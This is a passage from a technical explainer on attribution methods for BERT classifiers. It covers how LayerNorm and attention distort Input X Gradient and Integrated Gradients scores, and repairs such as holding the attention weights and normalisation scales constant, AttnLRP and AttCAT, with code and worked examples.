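The proof splits LayerNorm into two steps. The first subtracts the mean, which is a linear map and so conserves the sum of the scores. The second divides by the standard deviation, which does not conserve it. If every entry of the centred vector grows by 1 per cent, the standard deviation also grows by 1 per cent, so the result does not change. The signed sum of the scores at the input measures how the logit responds when the whole vector grows or shrinks, and LayerNorm makes that response zero.

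Ali and colleagues use $N$ for the number of tokens in this part of their paper, as if the mean and variance were taken across the sentence. BERT computes both over the 768 entries of one token's vector. The algebra is the same for any $N$ numbers, so in BERT the scores sum to zero at each token separately. The learned scale and shift don't restore the lost score, because the scale is a linear map and the shift, like a bias, absorbs part of the score.

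A three-dimensional example shows the loss. It omits the segment embedding, $\varepsilon$, and the learned scale and shift. A token's word embedding is (2, 2, −1) and its position embedding is (1, −1, 0), so their sum is (3, 1, −1), with mean 1 and variance 8/3. LayerNorm turns this sum into (1.225, 0, −1.225). The output is the dot product of the normalized vector with (1, 2, 0), which is 1.225.

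After LayerNorm, the gradient is (1, 2, 0) and the three scores are 1.225, 0 and 0, which sum to the output. Before LayerNorm, the gradient is (−0.306, 0.612, −0.306). The signed sum is +0.919 for the word embedding and −0.919 for the position embedding, so the token's total is 0.

### Consequences for token scores

BERT has a LayerNorm directly after the embedding sum, so the signed sum on the embedding sum is nearly zero for every token. The three terms illustrated in the discussion of hook points, 0.5, −0.8 and 0.1, show how the addition works, but they sum to −0.2 and a real BERT could not produce them. Its terms have to cancel:

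$$w_i \cdot g_i \approx -\,(p_i \cdot g_i + s_i \cdot g_i).$$

A word-embedding score is therefore the negative of the combined score of the position and segment embeddings at the same token. This is easy to check in a real model by hooking the input of `bert.embeddings.LayerNorm`, where the signed sums should be zero up to rounding. Scaling these sums for display would be misleading, because dividing by their norm turns rounding errors into strong colours.

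The word-embedding score still measures how the logit responds to the balance between the word embedding and the position and segment embeddings. LayerNorm's output depends only on the direction of their sum, so shrinking the word embedding by 1 per cent has the same effect as enlarging the other two by about 1 per cent. The score may be good enough for ranking words. But the scores of all the words need not add up to the logit, so they don't support a claim such as "this word supplied a third of the output".

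At the embedding sum, the signed sum and the mean of the products vanish, but the L1 and L2 norms don't. In the example, the three products are −0.919, 0.612 and 0.306, which add up to zero within rounding but have an L1 norm of 1.837 and an L2 norm of 1.146.

Each of the twelve layers contains two more LayerNorms, each applied to the sum of a block's input and output. The two terms of this sum must again have opposite scores. If the output of a feed-forward block has a signed sum of +0.7 at some position, the residual connection's copy of the block's input has −0.7.

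The hidden state entering the block also gets a score through the block itself. If the feed-forward block were homogeneous of degree one, that path would carry the full +0.7 back to the input, and the hidden state's score would be zero. In BERT, the remaining score comes from the block's biases and from GELU. The same holds for the attention block when scores are summed over all positions, except that the remainder comes from biases and from changes in the attention weights. The Layer Gradient X Activation scores of a lower layer can therefore be individually large while their total is a poor measure of the logit's size. This does not apply to the final hidden state at [CLS], because no LayerNorm lies between it and the classifier.

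### A path that Integrated Gradients cannot use

Integrated Gradients should do better, since its scores sum to the change in the output for any reference. But a zero reference at the embedding sum gives it a path on which almost nothing happens. The points on the path are $\alpha e$, with every embedding sum shrunk by the same factor $\alpha$. LayerNorm undoes the shrinking, so, ignoring $\varepsilon$, the logit $F$ satisfies $F(\alpha e) = F(e)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $e$ gives

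$$\nabla F(\alpha e) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \nabla F(e) .$$

The gradient at every point on the path has the direction of the gradient at the input and differs only in length. Software averages it over $m$ points, for example $\alpha = 1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$, which gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_j \approx e_j\, g_j\, \frac1m \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{m}{k} = \Big(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m\Big)\, e_j\, g_j .$$

The factor in brackets is about 5.19 for 100 points and 7.49 for 1,000. It is the same for every dimension of every token, so Integrated Gradients ranks the features in the same order as Input X Gradient. Placing the points differently changes the factor but not the ranking.

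The computed scores also fail to sum to $F(e) - F(0)$. All of that change occurs very near zero, where $\varepsilon$ is no longer negligible. In the three-dimensional example, the standard deviation reaches $10^{-6}$, the square root of $\varepsilon$, when $\alpha$ is about 0.0000006, which is far smaller than the step size in a grid of 1,000 equal steps. With 100 points, the word gets +4.77 and the position −4.77, which sum to zero. The exact integral gives +14.70 and −13.47, which sum to the correct 1.225, but each score is more than ten times the size of the output, so they explain it poorly.

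This may account for a curious result. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained classifiers to rely on artificial tokens and checked which methods ranked those tokens highest. On BERT, Input X Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference had the same precision in all nine combinations of dataset and artificial pattern. Some other features of their results fit as well:

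- Going from 100 to 1,000 steps changed nothing with the zero reference, as one would expect if the steps only alter a common factor.
- Explaining the probability instead of the logit made no difference with the zero reference, though it often made a large one with [MASK] as the reference. On a path where the logit is constant, the factor $p(1-p)$ is constant too.
- On a recurrent network, whose description includes no LayerNorm, the two methods gave different results.

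This explanation remains a conjecture. It requires the whole embedding sum to shrink, but Bastings and colleagues say they take gradients at the "input word embedding" and don't mention position embeddings. If only the word embeddings shrank, the vector entering LayerNorm would be $\alpha w_i + p_i + s_i$. Its direction would shift towards that of $p_i + s_i$ as $\alpha$ fell, so the model's output would change and the rankings could differ. The two methods' mean ranks also differ by one in a few cases, but they would be equal apart from rounding if the scores were exactly proportional.

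### Attention counts some contributions twice

Multiplication has the opposite effect to LayerNorm. In the earlier example $f = ab$, the two scores sum to $2f$. An attention head's output, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, is a sum of such products, in which both the weights and the values depend on the hidden states. A hidden state's score therefore includes both the value it supplies and its effect on the weights.

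The doubling isn't complete, because softmax limits how far the weights respond. Let $\theta_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64}$ be the matching score from which softmax computes $\alpha_{ij}$, and let $o_i$ be the head's output at position $i$. Leaving out biases, and writing $R$ for the signed sum over a vector's entries, the result of Ali and colleagues becomes

$$\sum_j R(h_j) = \sum_i R(o_i) + 2 \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(\theta, v)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i},$$

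where the left side counts only the score that reaches the hidden states $h_j$ through this head. $\mathrm{Cov}_i$ is the covariance between matching scores and values across the sentence, with the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ as probabilities. One of the two covariances arrives through the keys and the other through the queries. Ali and colleagues state the result for centred matching scores and inputs, but both extra terms in their proof are covariances in any case, so it holds without that assumption.

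The covariance is zero if all positions match the query equally well, or if one position gets all the attention. Otherwise it is rarely zero, because the same hidden states determine both the matching scores and the values. Depending on the gradient, the extra term can raise or lower the total, so some heads count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

Suppose an attention head uses one-dimensional vectors. Tokens A and B have hidden states 2 and 0, which serve as both their keys and their values, and a third token supplies the query, 1. The matching scores are 2 and 0, softmax turns them into weights of 0.881 and 0.119, and the output is 1.762. Under these weights, the covariance between keys and values is 0.420. Input X Gradient gives 2.182 to A, 0 to B and 0.420 to the query token. These scores total 2.602, 48 per cent more than the output.

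### Holding weights and scales constant

Ali and colleagues repair both steps by computing them normally in the forward pass and treating part of each as a constant in the backward pass. In attention the constants are the weights $\alpha_{ij}$. In LayerNorm the constant is the denominator $\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}$. What remains of each step is linear, so it conserves the sum except for what goes to biases. In terms of relevance propagation, the rule for attention becomes

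$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{\alpha_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_u \alpha_{iu}\, v_u}\, R(o_i)$$

for each dimension of the values, and the queries and keys get nothing. There is no need to program this rule. PyTorch's `detach` function stops the gradient at a chosen point, and ordinary Input X Gradient on the altered model gives the same scores. For the BERT classifier, the following is enough:

```python
class ConstantScaleLayerNorm(torch.nn.LayerNorm):
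    def forward(self, x):
        x = x - x.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
        scale = (x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + self.eps).rsqrt()
        return self.weight * x * scale.detach() + self.bias

def cut(module, inputs, output):
    return output.detach()

for m in model.modules():
    if isinstance(m, torch.nn.LayerNorm):
        m.__class__ = ConstantScaleLayerNorm
for layer in model.bert.encoder.layer:
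    layer.attention.self.query.register_forward_hook(cut)
    layer.attention.self.key.register_forward_hook(cut)
```

The attention weights depend only on the queries and keys, so cutting the gradient there makes the weights constant in the backward pass. The logits should be the same before and after the change, up to rounding. In Ali and colleagues' measurements, an explanation took 0.012 seconds with both changes and 0.017 seconds without them, because the backward pass has less to compute.

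In the LayerNorm example, the gradient at the embedding sum changes from (−0.306, 0.612, −0.306) to (0, 0.612, −0.612). The scores now sum to the output:

| | Word | Position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input X Gradient | +0.919 | −0.919 | 0 |
| With constant denominator | +1.837 | −0.612 | 1.225 |
| Fall in output when set to zero | +2.449 | −0.897 | – |

The last row gives the real effect of removing each embedding, with LayerNorm recomputed. The repaired score is closer to this effect for the word embedding, but plain Input X Gradient is closer for the position embedding. Conservation only constrains the total, so restoring it doesn't guarantee a better estimate for each part. The repaired scores are exact for a network whose LayerNorm always divides by 1.633, which matches the real network at this input but not in general.

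Conservation also requires counting the position's share. The word scores alone sum to 1.837, while the output is 1.225. In its subtitle, *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution "the missing ingredient" for explaining Transformers.

Even with both embeddings counted, the scores of a real BERT won't sum exactly to the logit, because biases account for part of it and because GELU and the pooler's tanh are not homogeneous of degree one. At an input of 2, for example, tanh returns 0.964, but the input's score is only about 15 per cent of the output's. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for Transformers used special rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions of the feed-forward blocks. The usual remedy for these functions is the identity rule, which passes the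 output's whole score to the input.

### Tests of the repair

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation by plotting the sum of the scores against the model's output. They used a text classifier trained on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and a graph Transformer trained on handwritten digits. With the repair, the sums followed the output closely, apart from small deviations that they attributed to biases. The plain Input X Gradient sums did not follow it, and on the digits they were almost anticorrelated with the output.

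They then tested the ranking of tokens. Starting from a text of only "unknown" tokens, they restored the original tokens from highest score to lowest and recorded the probability of the correct class. The area under the resulting probability curve is larger if the tokens that support the class come first.

| Dataset | Random order | Input X Gradient | Constant attention | Constant LayerNorm scale | Both |
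|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.673 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| SST-2 | 0.664 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Tweets, hate | 0.640 | 0.772 | 0.797 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Semaine dialogues | 0.432 | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.593 | 0.606 |

Most of the gain comes from the LayerNorm change. Holding only the attention weights constant helps a little on most datasets and slightly hurts results on IMDB. A second test removed the tokens with the smallest absolute scores first and measured the squared change in the logits, which should stay small. With both changes, this error fell from 2.10 to 1.56 on SST-2 and from 0.87 to 0.65 on IMDB. Holding only the attention weights constant raised the error on two of the seven text datasets.

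Ali and colleagues took only the tokenizer and embeddings from BERT, so their text models weren't fully pre-trained BERTs. Their SST-2 classifier was 81.3 per cent accurate, against 93.1 per cent for the BERT-base classifier of Bastings and colleagues. The gain from the repair may therefore be larger or smaller in a fine-tuned BERT.

They did apply it to DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT, to look for gender bias in a sentiment classifier. They explained the difference between the positive and negative outputs and compared the scores of names. Male and female names did not differ consistently, but "lee", "barry" and "coen" pushed most strongly towards positive, while "saddam hussein" and "castro" were among the strongest towards negative. This shows a use for the repaired scores but doesn't test whether they are right.

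### What constant attention leaves out

With the attention weights held constant, the scores measure what each token contributes under those weights and ignore how the weights were determined. A word whose only effect is to direct attention towards other words therefore gets a score of zero. In the example with tokens A and B, the repaired score of the query is 0, even though setting the query to zero would make the two weights equal and lower the output from 1.762 to 1.

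Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object to this omission. Their method sends scores through the attention weights as well. Where a weight multiplies a value, each gets half of the product's score. The weights' share then goes back through softmax by the rule

$$R(\theta_j) = \theta_j \Big( R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j \sum_u R(\alpha_u) \Big),$$

given here for a single query, and the score of each $\theta_j$ is divided equally between query and key. Softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so Achtibat and colleagues treat part of its output as a hidden bias, which absorbs some of the score.

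| Method | Token A | Query token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input X Gradient | 2.18 | 0.42 | 2.60 |
| Constant attention | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| Fall in output when set to zero | 1.76 | 0.76 | – |

AttnLRP gives the query some credit, but it also halves the credit of A, even though removing A would remove the entire output. The same problem appears in the product $f = ab$, where removing either factor removes the whole output. Input X Gradient gives each factor a score equal to the whole output, which matches the effect of removing it but violates conservation, because the scores sum to twice the output. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the output. Treating the attention weights as constants gives all the credit to the value and none to the weight. The better choice depends on whether the user wants shares of a total or the effects of removing tokens.

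Another drawback of splitting products in half is that the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, where the inputs are 2, 3 and 4. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\, x_3$, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. Input X Gradient gives each input 24 in both cases, because the function and its gradient are the same. The paper also reports this dependence in a small attention network without softmax, where AttnLRP scores for two orders of multiplication had a correlation of 0.79.

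They also compared AttnLRP with constant attention on BERT-base itself. Their standard was leave-one-out, which masks one token at a time and measures the change in the logit. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting from the least relevant and once from the most relevant, and took the difference between the two results, which should be large for a good method.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal difference | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal difference |
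|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, constant attention agrees much better with the effects of masking single tokens. On IMDB the two methods are nearly equal, perhaps because long reviews repeat the same evidence. You et al. switched off the softmax rule layer by layer and found the largest gains in the middle and later layers. They suggest that softmax in those layers responds so weakly to small changes that a local approximation can't capture the effect of removing a token.

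The removal differences are a reason not to treat leave-one-out as the truth. On IMDB, leave-one-out does less than half as well as either propagation method at ordering tokens for cumulative removal, because it measures each token with all the others still present. You et al. didn't include plain Input X Gradient, so their experiment supports choosing constant attention over AttnLRP on BERT but doesn't measure how much either improves on plain Input X Gradient.

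### Later uses of the same idea

Researchers who study the internals of language models have also adopted the practice of holding attention weights and normalisation scales constant. *RelP* (2025) applies it to attribution patching by keeping the difference between two activations and replacing the ordinary gradient with one from a modified backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this method with constant attention weights and normalisation scales, and halves the gradient wherever a feed-forward block multiplies two computed quantities. Attribution graphs, which trace a language model's output back through learned features, freeze attention and normalisation in the same way. The graph therefore describes how information moved through the model given the attention weights for one text, but explaining where those weights came from requires a separate analysis.

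The choice between holding attention constant and propagating through it is still open. *Playing the network backward* (2026) groups DAVE, a 2026 method for image Transformers, with Ali and colleagues' approach, and presents AttnLRP as the alternative that propagates through the softmax and the product of queries and keys. *HiLRP* (2026), also for images, holds attention weights and LayerNorm denominators constant and applies the identity rule to GELU. It also stops with an error if any normalisation layer runs unmodified, which is a sensible precaution because a single unmodified LayerNorm can reduce the sum of the scores to almost zero without changing the prediction.

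Other work has made the propagation rules easier to apply. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers* documents a library for AttnLRP that scores every neuron as well as the input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance rules to the graph of operations that PyTorch-style software records during the forward pass, so the user doesn't have to rewrite each type of layer. *LIG* (2026) instead computes Integrated Gradients separately across each attention block, feed-forward block and whole layer. The contributions then add up at every boundary without special rules, but each boundary needs its own path and reference.

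A comparison in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) suggests that the benefit of AttnLRP's special rules for attention and LayerNorm depends heavily on the task. The paper uses each method to rank attention heads and feed-forward blocks in language models, then scores the method by how well the selected components perform the task (higher is better). On four tests of subject–verb agreement, Input X Gradient and AttnLRP scored within 0.02 of each other. On four arithmetic tasks, Input X Gradient scored 0.14 each time and AttnLRP scored between 0.72 and 1.19. On a set of easy science questions, Input X Gradient scored 1.18 and AttnLRP scored 0.99. Integrated Gradients beat AttnLRP on all ten tasks, so these special rules aren't the only way to avoid the failures of a single local gradient.

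## What a score on a hidden state says about a token

Even a layer score that satisfied conservation exactly would belong to the vector at a position, and after a few layers that vector holds information from other tokens too. Take the hidden state at "film" after layer 6 in "The film did not empower us." Suppose it is the sum of a vector $a$ that comes from "film" itself and a vector $b$ that attention has brought in from "not". The score at that position is then

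$$h^6_i \cdot g^6_i = a \cdot g^6_i + b \cdot g^6_i .$$

If the two terms are −0.2 and 0.9, the position has a score of 0.7. A display that colours tokens by score would show "film" as evidence for "negative", although the evidence came from "not". The score is still correct for the hidden state, because to first order the logit would fall by 0.7 if the hidden state at "film" were zero. Whether the display misleads depends on how thoroughly BERT mixes information between tokens, and the published measurements of this seem at first to disagree.

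### How much of a token stays in place

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested whether a hidden state still shows which token it started from. They passed 408 texts, containing 21,723 tokens, through pre-trained BERT-base and trained a linear map from the hidden states back to the embedding sums. For each hidden state, they looked for the embedding sum in the same text that was closest to the map's output. After layer 12, the closest one belonged to the right token 93 per cent of the time. A map trained on layer 1 found fewer than 70 per cent of the tokens when applied to the last two layers, so the form in which BERT stores a token's identity changes with depth.

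A vector can identify its token and still consist mostly of other material. To measure the mixture, Brunner and colleagues computed how sensitive the hidden state at position $j$ is to the embedding sum at each position $i$, and turned the results into shares:

$$c^l_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial h^l_j / \partial e_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h^l_j / \partial e_k \rVert} .$$

They call this Hidden Token Attribution. A token's median share of its own hidden state was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent after the sixth and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth. Through layer 3, a token always had the largest share of its own hidden state. In the last two layers, some other token had a larger share in 30 per cent of cases.

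Other work finds that tokens largely stay where they are. Modarressi and colleagues describe a 2021 analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues, who split the output of an attention block at position $i$ into a part $u_{ij}$ from each position $j$. The part $u_{ii}$ includes the residual connection. Their mixing ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} u_{ij} \rVert}{\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} u_{ij} \rVert + \lVert u_{ii} \rVert} ,$$

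and it came out low, which means that a position mostly passes on its own vector. Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT*, cite a similar estimate, that information in BERT goes through the residual connection three times as often as through the attention heads.

These findings can be reconciled. The mixing ratio describes a single block, while Brunner and colleagues measure the cumulative mixing since the embeddings. If every layer kept 80 per cent of a position's own content, and none of the lost content returned, only 7 per cent would remain after twelve layers. The two measures also add contributions differently. Brunner and colleagues add their sizes, whereas the mixing ratio adds them as vectors and then takes the length. In a text of 58 tokens, the average in their data, a token's own share of 10.7 per cent leaves an average of about 1.6 per cent for each of the other 57. If those 57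 contributions were equal in size and pointed in unrelated directions, their vector sum would have a length of about 11.8 on the same scale, slightly more than the token's own 10.7.

The word at a position is usually the best single guess about what its hidden state contains, but in the upper layers it describes the whole vector poorly. Most of the mixing is local. Brunner and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours contribute the most at every depth, though distant tokens contribute more in later layers than in earlier ones. This suggests that a score on the wrong word will often be only a word or two away from the right one. One exception is [CLS], which in pre-trained BERT draws mainly on tokens around the separator between two texts, probably because of the next-sentence task in pre-training.

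Hidden Token Attribution doesn't involve the classifier, so a token can have a large share in a hidden state but contribute only in directions that don't affect the logit. Brunner and colleagues chose the gradient's norm because they wanted absolute amounts, and they note that the dot product of embedding and gradient would be the natural choice for measuring positive and negative contributions to a decision. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) applies the same formula to single attention heads and points out that it works between any two connected vectors in the model.

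### Tracing one position's score to the words

The chain rule offers a class-specific version of the same measurement. Everything that a word embedding $w_i$ does to the logit goes through the hidden states of layer $l$, so its Input X Gradient score splits exactly by position:

$$w_i \cdot \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial w_i} = \sum_j M_{ji}, \qquad M_{ji} = g^l_j \cdot \Big( \frac{\partial h^l_j}{\partial w_i}\, w_i \Big) .$$

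The entry $M_{ji}$ is the part of word $i$'s score that passes through position $j$ at layer $l$. In the example, a large entry for "not" in the row for "film" would reveal where the evidence came from. Computing the matrix takes one partial backward pass for each position:

```python
w = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids).detach().requires_grad_()
out = model(inputs_embeds=w, attention_mask=mask, output_hidden_states=True)
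h = out.hidden_states[6]                                  # after layer 6
g, = torch.autograd.grad(out.logits[0, k], h, retain_graph=True)

rows = []
for j in range(h.shape[1]):
    part = torch.zeros_like(g)
    part[0, j] = g[0, j]
    b, = torch.autograd.grad(h, w, grad_outputs=part, retain_graph=True)
    rows.append((w * b).sum(-1)[0])
M = torch.stack(rows).detach()                            # 10 x 10
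```

Each column of `M` adds up to the Input X Gradient score of one of the ten tokens, but the rows do not add up to the positions' Layer Gradient X Activation scores, because the layers below the cut have biases, LayerNorms and attention, and the position and segment embeddings also contribute. The matrix has every weakness of a local gradient, but it is still a better guide to the words behind a hidden state than assuming that each position represents its own token.

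### Why the scores collect at [CLS]

As the comparison with Grad-CAM showed, only [CLS] has a nonzero gradient after layer 12 of an ordinary BERT classifier, so it has the whole score. If the classifier is a single linear map without the pooler, with weights $W_k$ and bias $b_k$ for class $k$, that score is

$$W_k \cdot h^{12}_1 = z_k - b_k .$$

This is the logit less its bias, which the user already knew, and it contains no information about individual words.

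One layer down, the other positions matter only through the keys and values that [CLS] reads in layer 12. Consider one head, with $u$ as the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output $o_1$ at [CLS]. The gradients with respect to the value at position $i$ and to its matching score are

$$\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial v_i} = \alpha_{1i}\, u, \qquad \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial \theta_{1i}} = \alpha_{1i}\, (v_i - o_1) \cdot u .$$

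Both contain the attention weight $\alpha_{1i}$. If the attention weight from [CLS] to a position is close to zero in every head of layer 12, the hidden state at that position after layer 11 has almost no gradient, whatever it contains. Hidden states from earlier layers have more routes to [CLS]. After layer 10, the information at "not" can reach [CLS] in layer 11, stay in place and reach it in layer 12, or move to "film" first.

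The earlier attention example with tokens A and B shows that moving the hook can change the scores abruptly, even though the model and prediction stay the same. Suppose [CLS] is the query token and the classifier reads the head's output directly. With the hook below the head, A scores 2.18 and [CLS] scores 0.42. With the hook above the head, A scores 0 and [CLS] scores 1.76.

Even if "not" decides the prediction, one would therefore expect its score to shrink from layer to layer while the score at [CLS] grows. This pattern shows that the information has moved, but not whether the model has stopped relying on the word. For a [CLS] classifier, scores at the embeddings or the first layers are the most informative about words, and scores after the last layer give no information about them.

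### Mean pooling, where the scores are exact

Some classifiers average the hidden states of all the tokens instead of reading [CLS]. With a linear map on top of the average, the logit is

$$z_k = W_k \cdot \Big( \frac1n \sum_i h_i \Big) + b_k = \sum_i \frac{W_k \cdot h_i}{n} + b_k .$$

The gradient at every position is $W_k / n$, so the signed sum at position $i$ is the $i$-th term of the last sum. The scores add up to the logit minus the bias. The computation above the cut has no nonlinearity, so each score is also the exact effect on the logit of setting its hidden state to zero.

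Setting a hidden state to zero, however, is different from leaving the token out of the average. Suppose three tokens have scores of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.2, and the bias is 0.1, so the logit is 1.6. Zeroing the second hidden state lowers the logit to 1.1. Leaving it out and dividing by two instead of three gives $(1.2 - 0.2) \times 3/2 + 0.1$, which is 1.6 again. Leaving a token out lowers the logit only if its score is above the average score, here 0.5, so leaving out a token with a positive score can raise the logit.

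This exactness applies only to positions. The averaged vectors have already passed through attention layers, so the score at the position of "film" may still be partly due to "not".

### Which vectors hold the answer to a probing task

*Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) used mean pooling to examine each layer of BERT. A probing task tests whether a model's vectors contain a piece of information, such as the tense of the main verb, by training a small classifier to predict it from those vectors. High accuracy shows that the information is there, but not which tokens hold it.

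They took five tasks from SentEval, a collection with 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences per task, and trained a separate classifier for every layer of pre-trained BERT-base. Its input was the average of the hidden states, without [CLS] and padding. The average was often the better input: at layer 7, for instance, it raised accuracy on sentence length by 0.31 compared with [CLS]. For each hidden state they then computed

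$$\mathrm{Score}_c(h^l_i) = \frac{\partial y^l_c}{\partial h^l_{\mathrm{avg}}} \cdot h^l_i ,$$

where $h^l_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the average and $y^l_c$ is the probability of the correct class $c$. This is Layer Gradient X Activation with a signed sum, except for a factor of $n$, since they differentiate with respect to the average and not the individual hidden state. The factor doesn't alter the ranking within a sentence, but it enlarges the scores of long sentences relative to short ones. Because they explain a probability, the exact split of the logit doesn't carry over to their scores.

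| Task | Accuracy, layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Tokens with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.44 | [SEP] and full stop, in higher layers |
| Number of the object | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | a, an, ##s |
| Tense of the main verb | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.89 | ##ed, ##s |
| Two adjacent words swapped | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.89 | The swapped words |
| Two clauses swapped | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.72 | and, but |

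For sentence length, Mohebbi and colleagues trained the classifier to predict the number of words and rounded its output before checking it. They ranked frequent tokens by the absolute size of their scores. In the higher layers, the top tokens included the full stop and [SEP], the separator at the end. This makes sense because the position of the last token indicates the length of the sentence. To check, they plotted the hidden states of four frequent tokens in two dimensions and coloured them by position. In the last layers, the hidden states of [SEP] and the full stop still formed a clear pattern by position, while those of "the" and "and" did not.

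The scores alone could not have shown whether [SEP] carries information about length. With zero as the reference, [SEP] could have scored high even if its hidden state were nearly the same everywhere. Its dot product would then have been large but constant, acting as an extra bias and giving the classifier no information about length. The plots make that unlikely. A more direct test would leave [SEP] out of the average and measure how much worse the length estimates become.

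The results for ##s are also evidence of mixing. The tokenizer produces this token when it splits the ending off a verb such as "reads" or a plural such as "books". After the first few layers, the hidden states of ##s form two separate clusters, one for each use. The verbs "does" and "works", which the tokenizer leaves whole, lie near the verb cluster, and "men" and "children" lie near the plural one. The word embedding of ##s is the same in both uses, so the information that separates the clusters must come from the surrounding tokens. A high score on ##s at layer 9 is therefore a score for a summary of its context, stored at that position, rather than for the letter "s" itself.

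The dataset doesn't record which two words were swapped, so Mohebbi and colleagues made their own swaps in the original test sentences and correlated the scores with a list of 1s and 0s marking the swapped tokens. The correlation rose steeply over the first few layers in the altered sentences but not in the originals. They also took two measurements that need no classifier. The first was the distance between each token's hidden state before and after the swap. For the swapped tokens, this distance rose and fell across the layers in step with the classifier's accuracy. The second was how much each position takes from every other through attention, counting the size of the value vectors as well as the attention weights. The swap changed this mostly in and around the swapped pair, and the change spread only slightly in higher layers.

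The task with swapped clauses gave a similar result. "The glass broke and I cut myself" and "I cut myself and the glass broke" are both grammatical, but only the first puts the events in a sensible order. Scores were high at "and" and "but". Swapping the clauses markedly changed the hidden states of these conjunctions but hardly changed those of the other words.

Because the classifier has to be trained, the scores might depend more on the classifier than on BERT. Mohebbi and colleagues trained new classifiers on a tenth of the data and correlated their scores with the original ones sentence by sentence. Averaged over the layers, the Pearson correlation was 0.84 for tense and for swapped words, 0.80 for length, 0.63 for swapped clauses, and 0.60 for object number. The classifier therefore affects the scores somewhat, at least for the last two tasks.

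The attributions show only which vectors a probing classifier relies on, and the distances show that those vectors change when the sentence does. Neither shows that BERT uses the information in later layers, because the probing classifier is not part of BERT. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes an experiment that would. It describes a network that adds three numbers, with one internal location for $x + y$ and another for $z$. For the input (1, 2, 3), both locations hold a 3, and if the network stores plain numbers, both have a score of 3. The scores can't show that one is a sum and the other a copy. Activation patching can test this by replacing the 3 in the first location with the 9 it holds for (4, 5, 6) during the run on (1, 2, 3). If that location holds $x + y$, the output should be 12.

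Geiger and colleagues used such swaps on a BERT classifier for logical inference between sentences, which reads the final [CLS] state and was 88.5 per cent accurate. They conclude that the classifier partly follows the tree-shaped reasoning used to generate the dataset's labels. Their method needs a hypothesis about what each vector stands for, and attribution scores can help narrow down where to look.

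### AttCAT and its successor

Several methods try to turn scores on hidden states into scores for words by combining layers. AttCAT, from Qiang and colleagues, starts with Layer Gradient X Activation at every layer, multiplies the result at each position by an attention weight, and adds up the layers. With the 768 products summed, the score of token $i$ is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{12} \bar\alpha^l_i\, \big( h^l_i \cdot g^l_i \big) ,$$

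where $\bar\alpha^l_i$ is the attention weight of token $i$ in layer $l$, averaged over the heads. This has to mean the attention that a token receives. The weights with which one token attends to all the others add up to one, so their average would be the same for every token.

Qiang and colleagues motivate the product by assuming that the output is a linear function of all the hidden states in the last layer. This is true of mean pooling with a linear classifier. With a [CLS] classifier, the last layer contributes nothing to any word's score. They also assume that the hidden state at position $i$ still represents token $i$ plus its interactions with other tokens, so those interactions count towards token $i$.

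The attention factor is harder to justify. The gradient has already passed through the attention of all the layers above, so the product alone reflects interactions between tokens, which Qiang and colleagues argue it ignores. The formula also applies the attention weights of layer $l$ to the hidden states of layer $l$, although those weights determine how the layer combines the hidden states of layer $l-1$.

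Summing scores across layers also gives higher totals to tokens whose information stays in place for many layers. If "not" has a score of 0.5 after each of the first three layers, and its information then moves to [CLS], its total is 1.5 before the attention factor. If "us" keeps a score of 0.2 for ten layers, its total is 2. The sum also no longer estimates the effect of any single change to the model.

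Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, found that AttCAT misses the word "slow" when it explains why BERT classified "It is very slow." as negative. They attribute this to parts of the activations that are irrelevant to the class. To fix it, they replace the zero reference with the hidden state at the same position in a training text for which the model's score for the class is below 0.001. They repeat this with 30 reference texts per class, then test each resulting set of scores by deleting the highest-scoring tokens one at a time. The final scores are the average of the sets for which the class probability drops the most.

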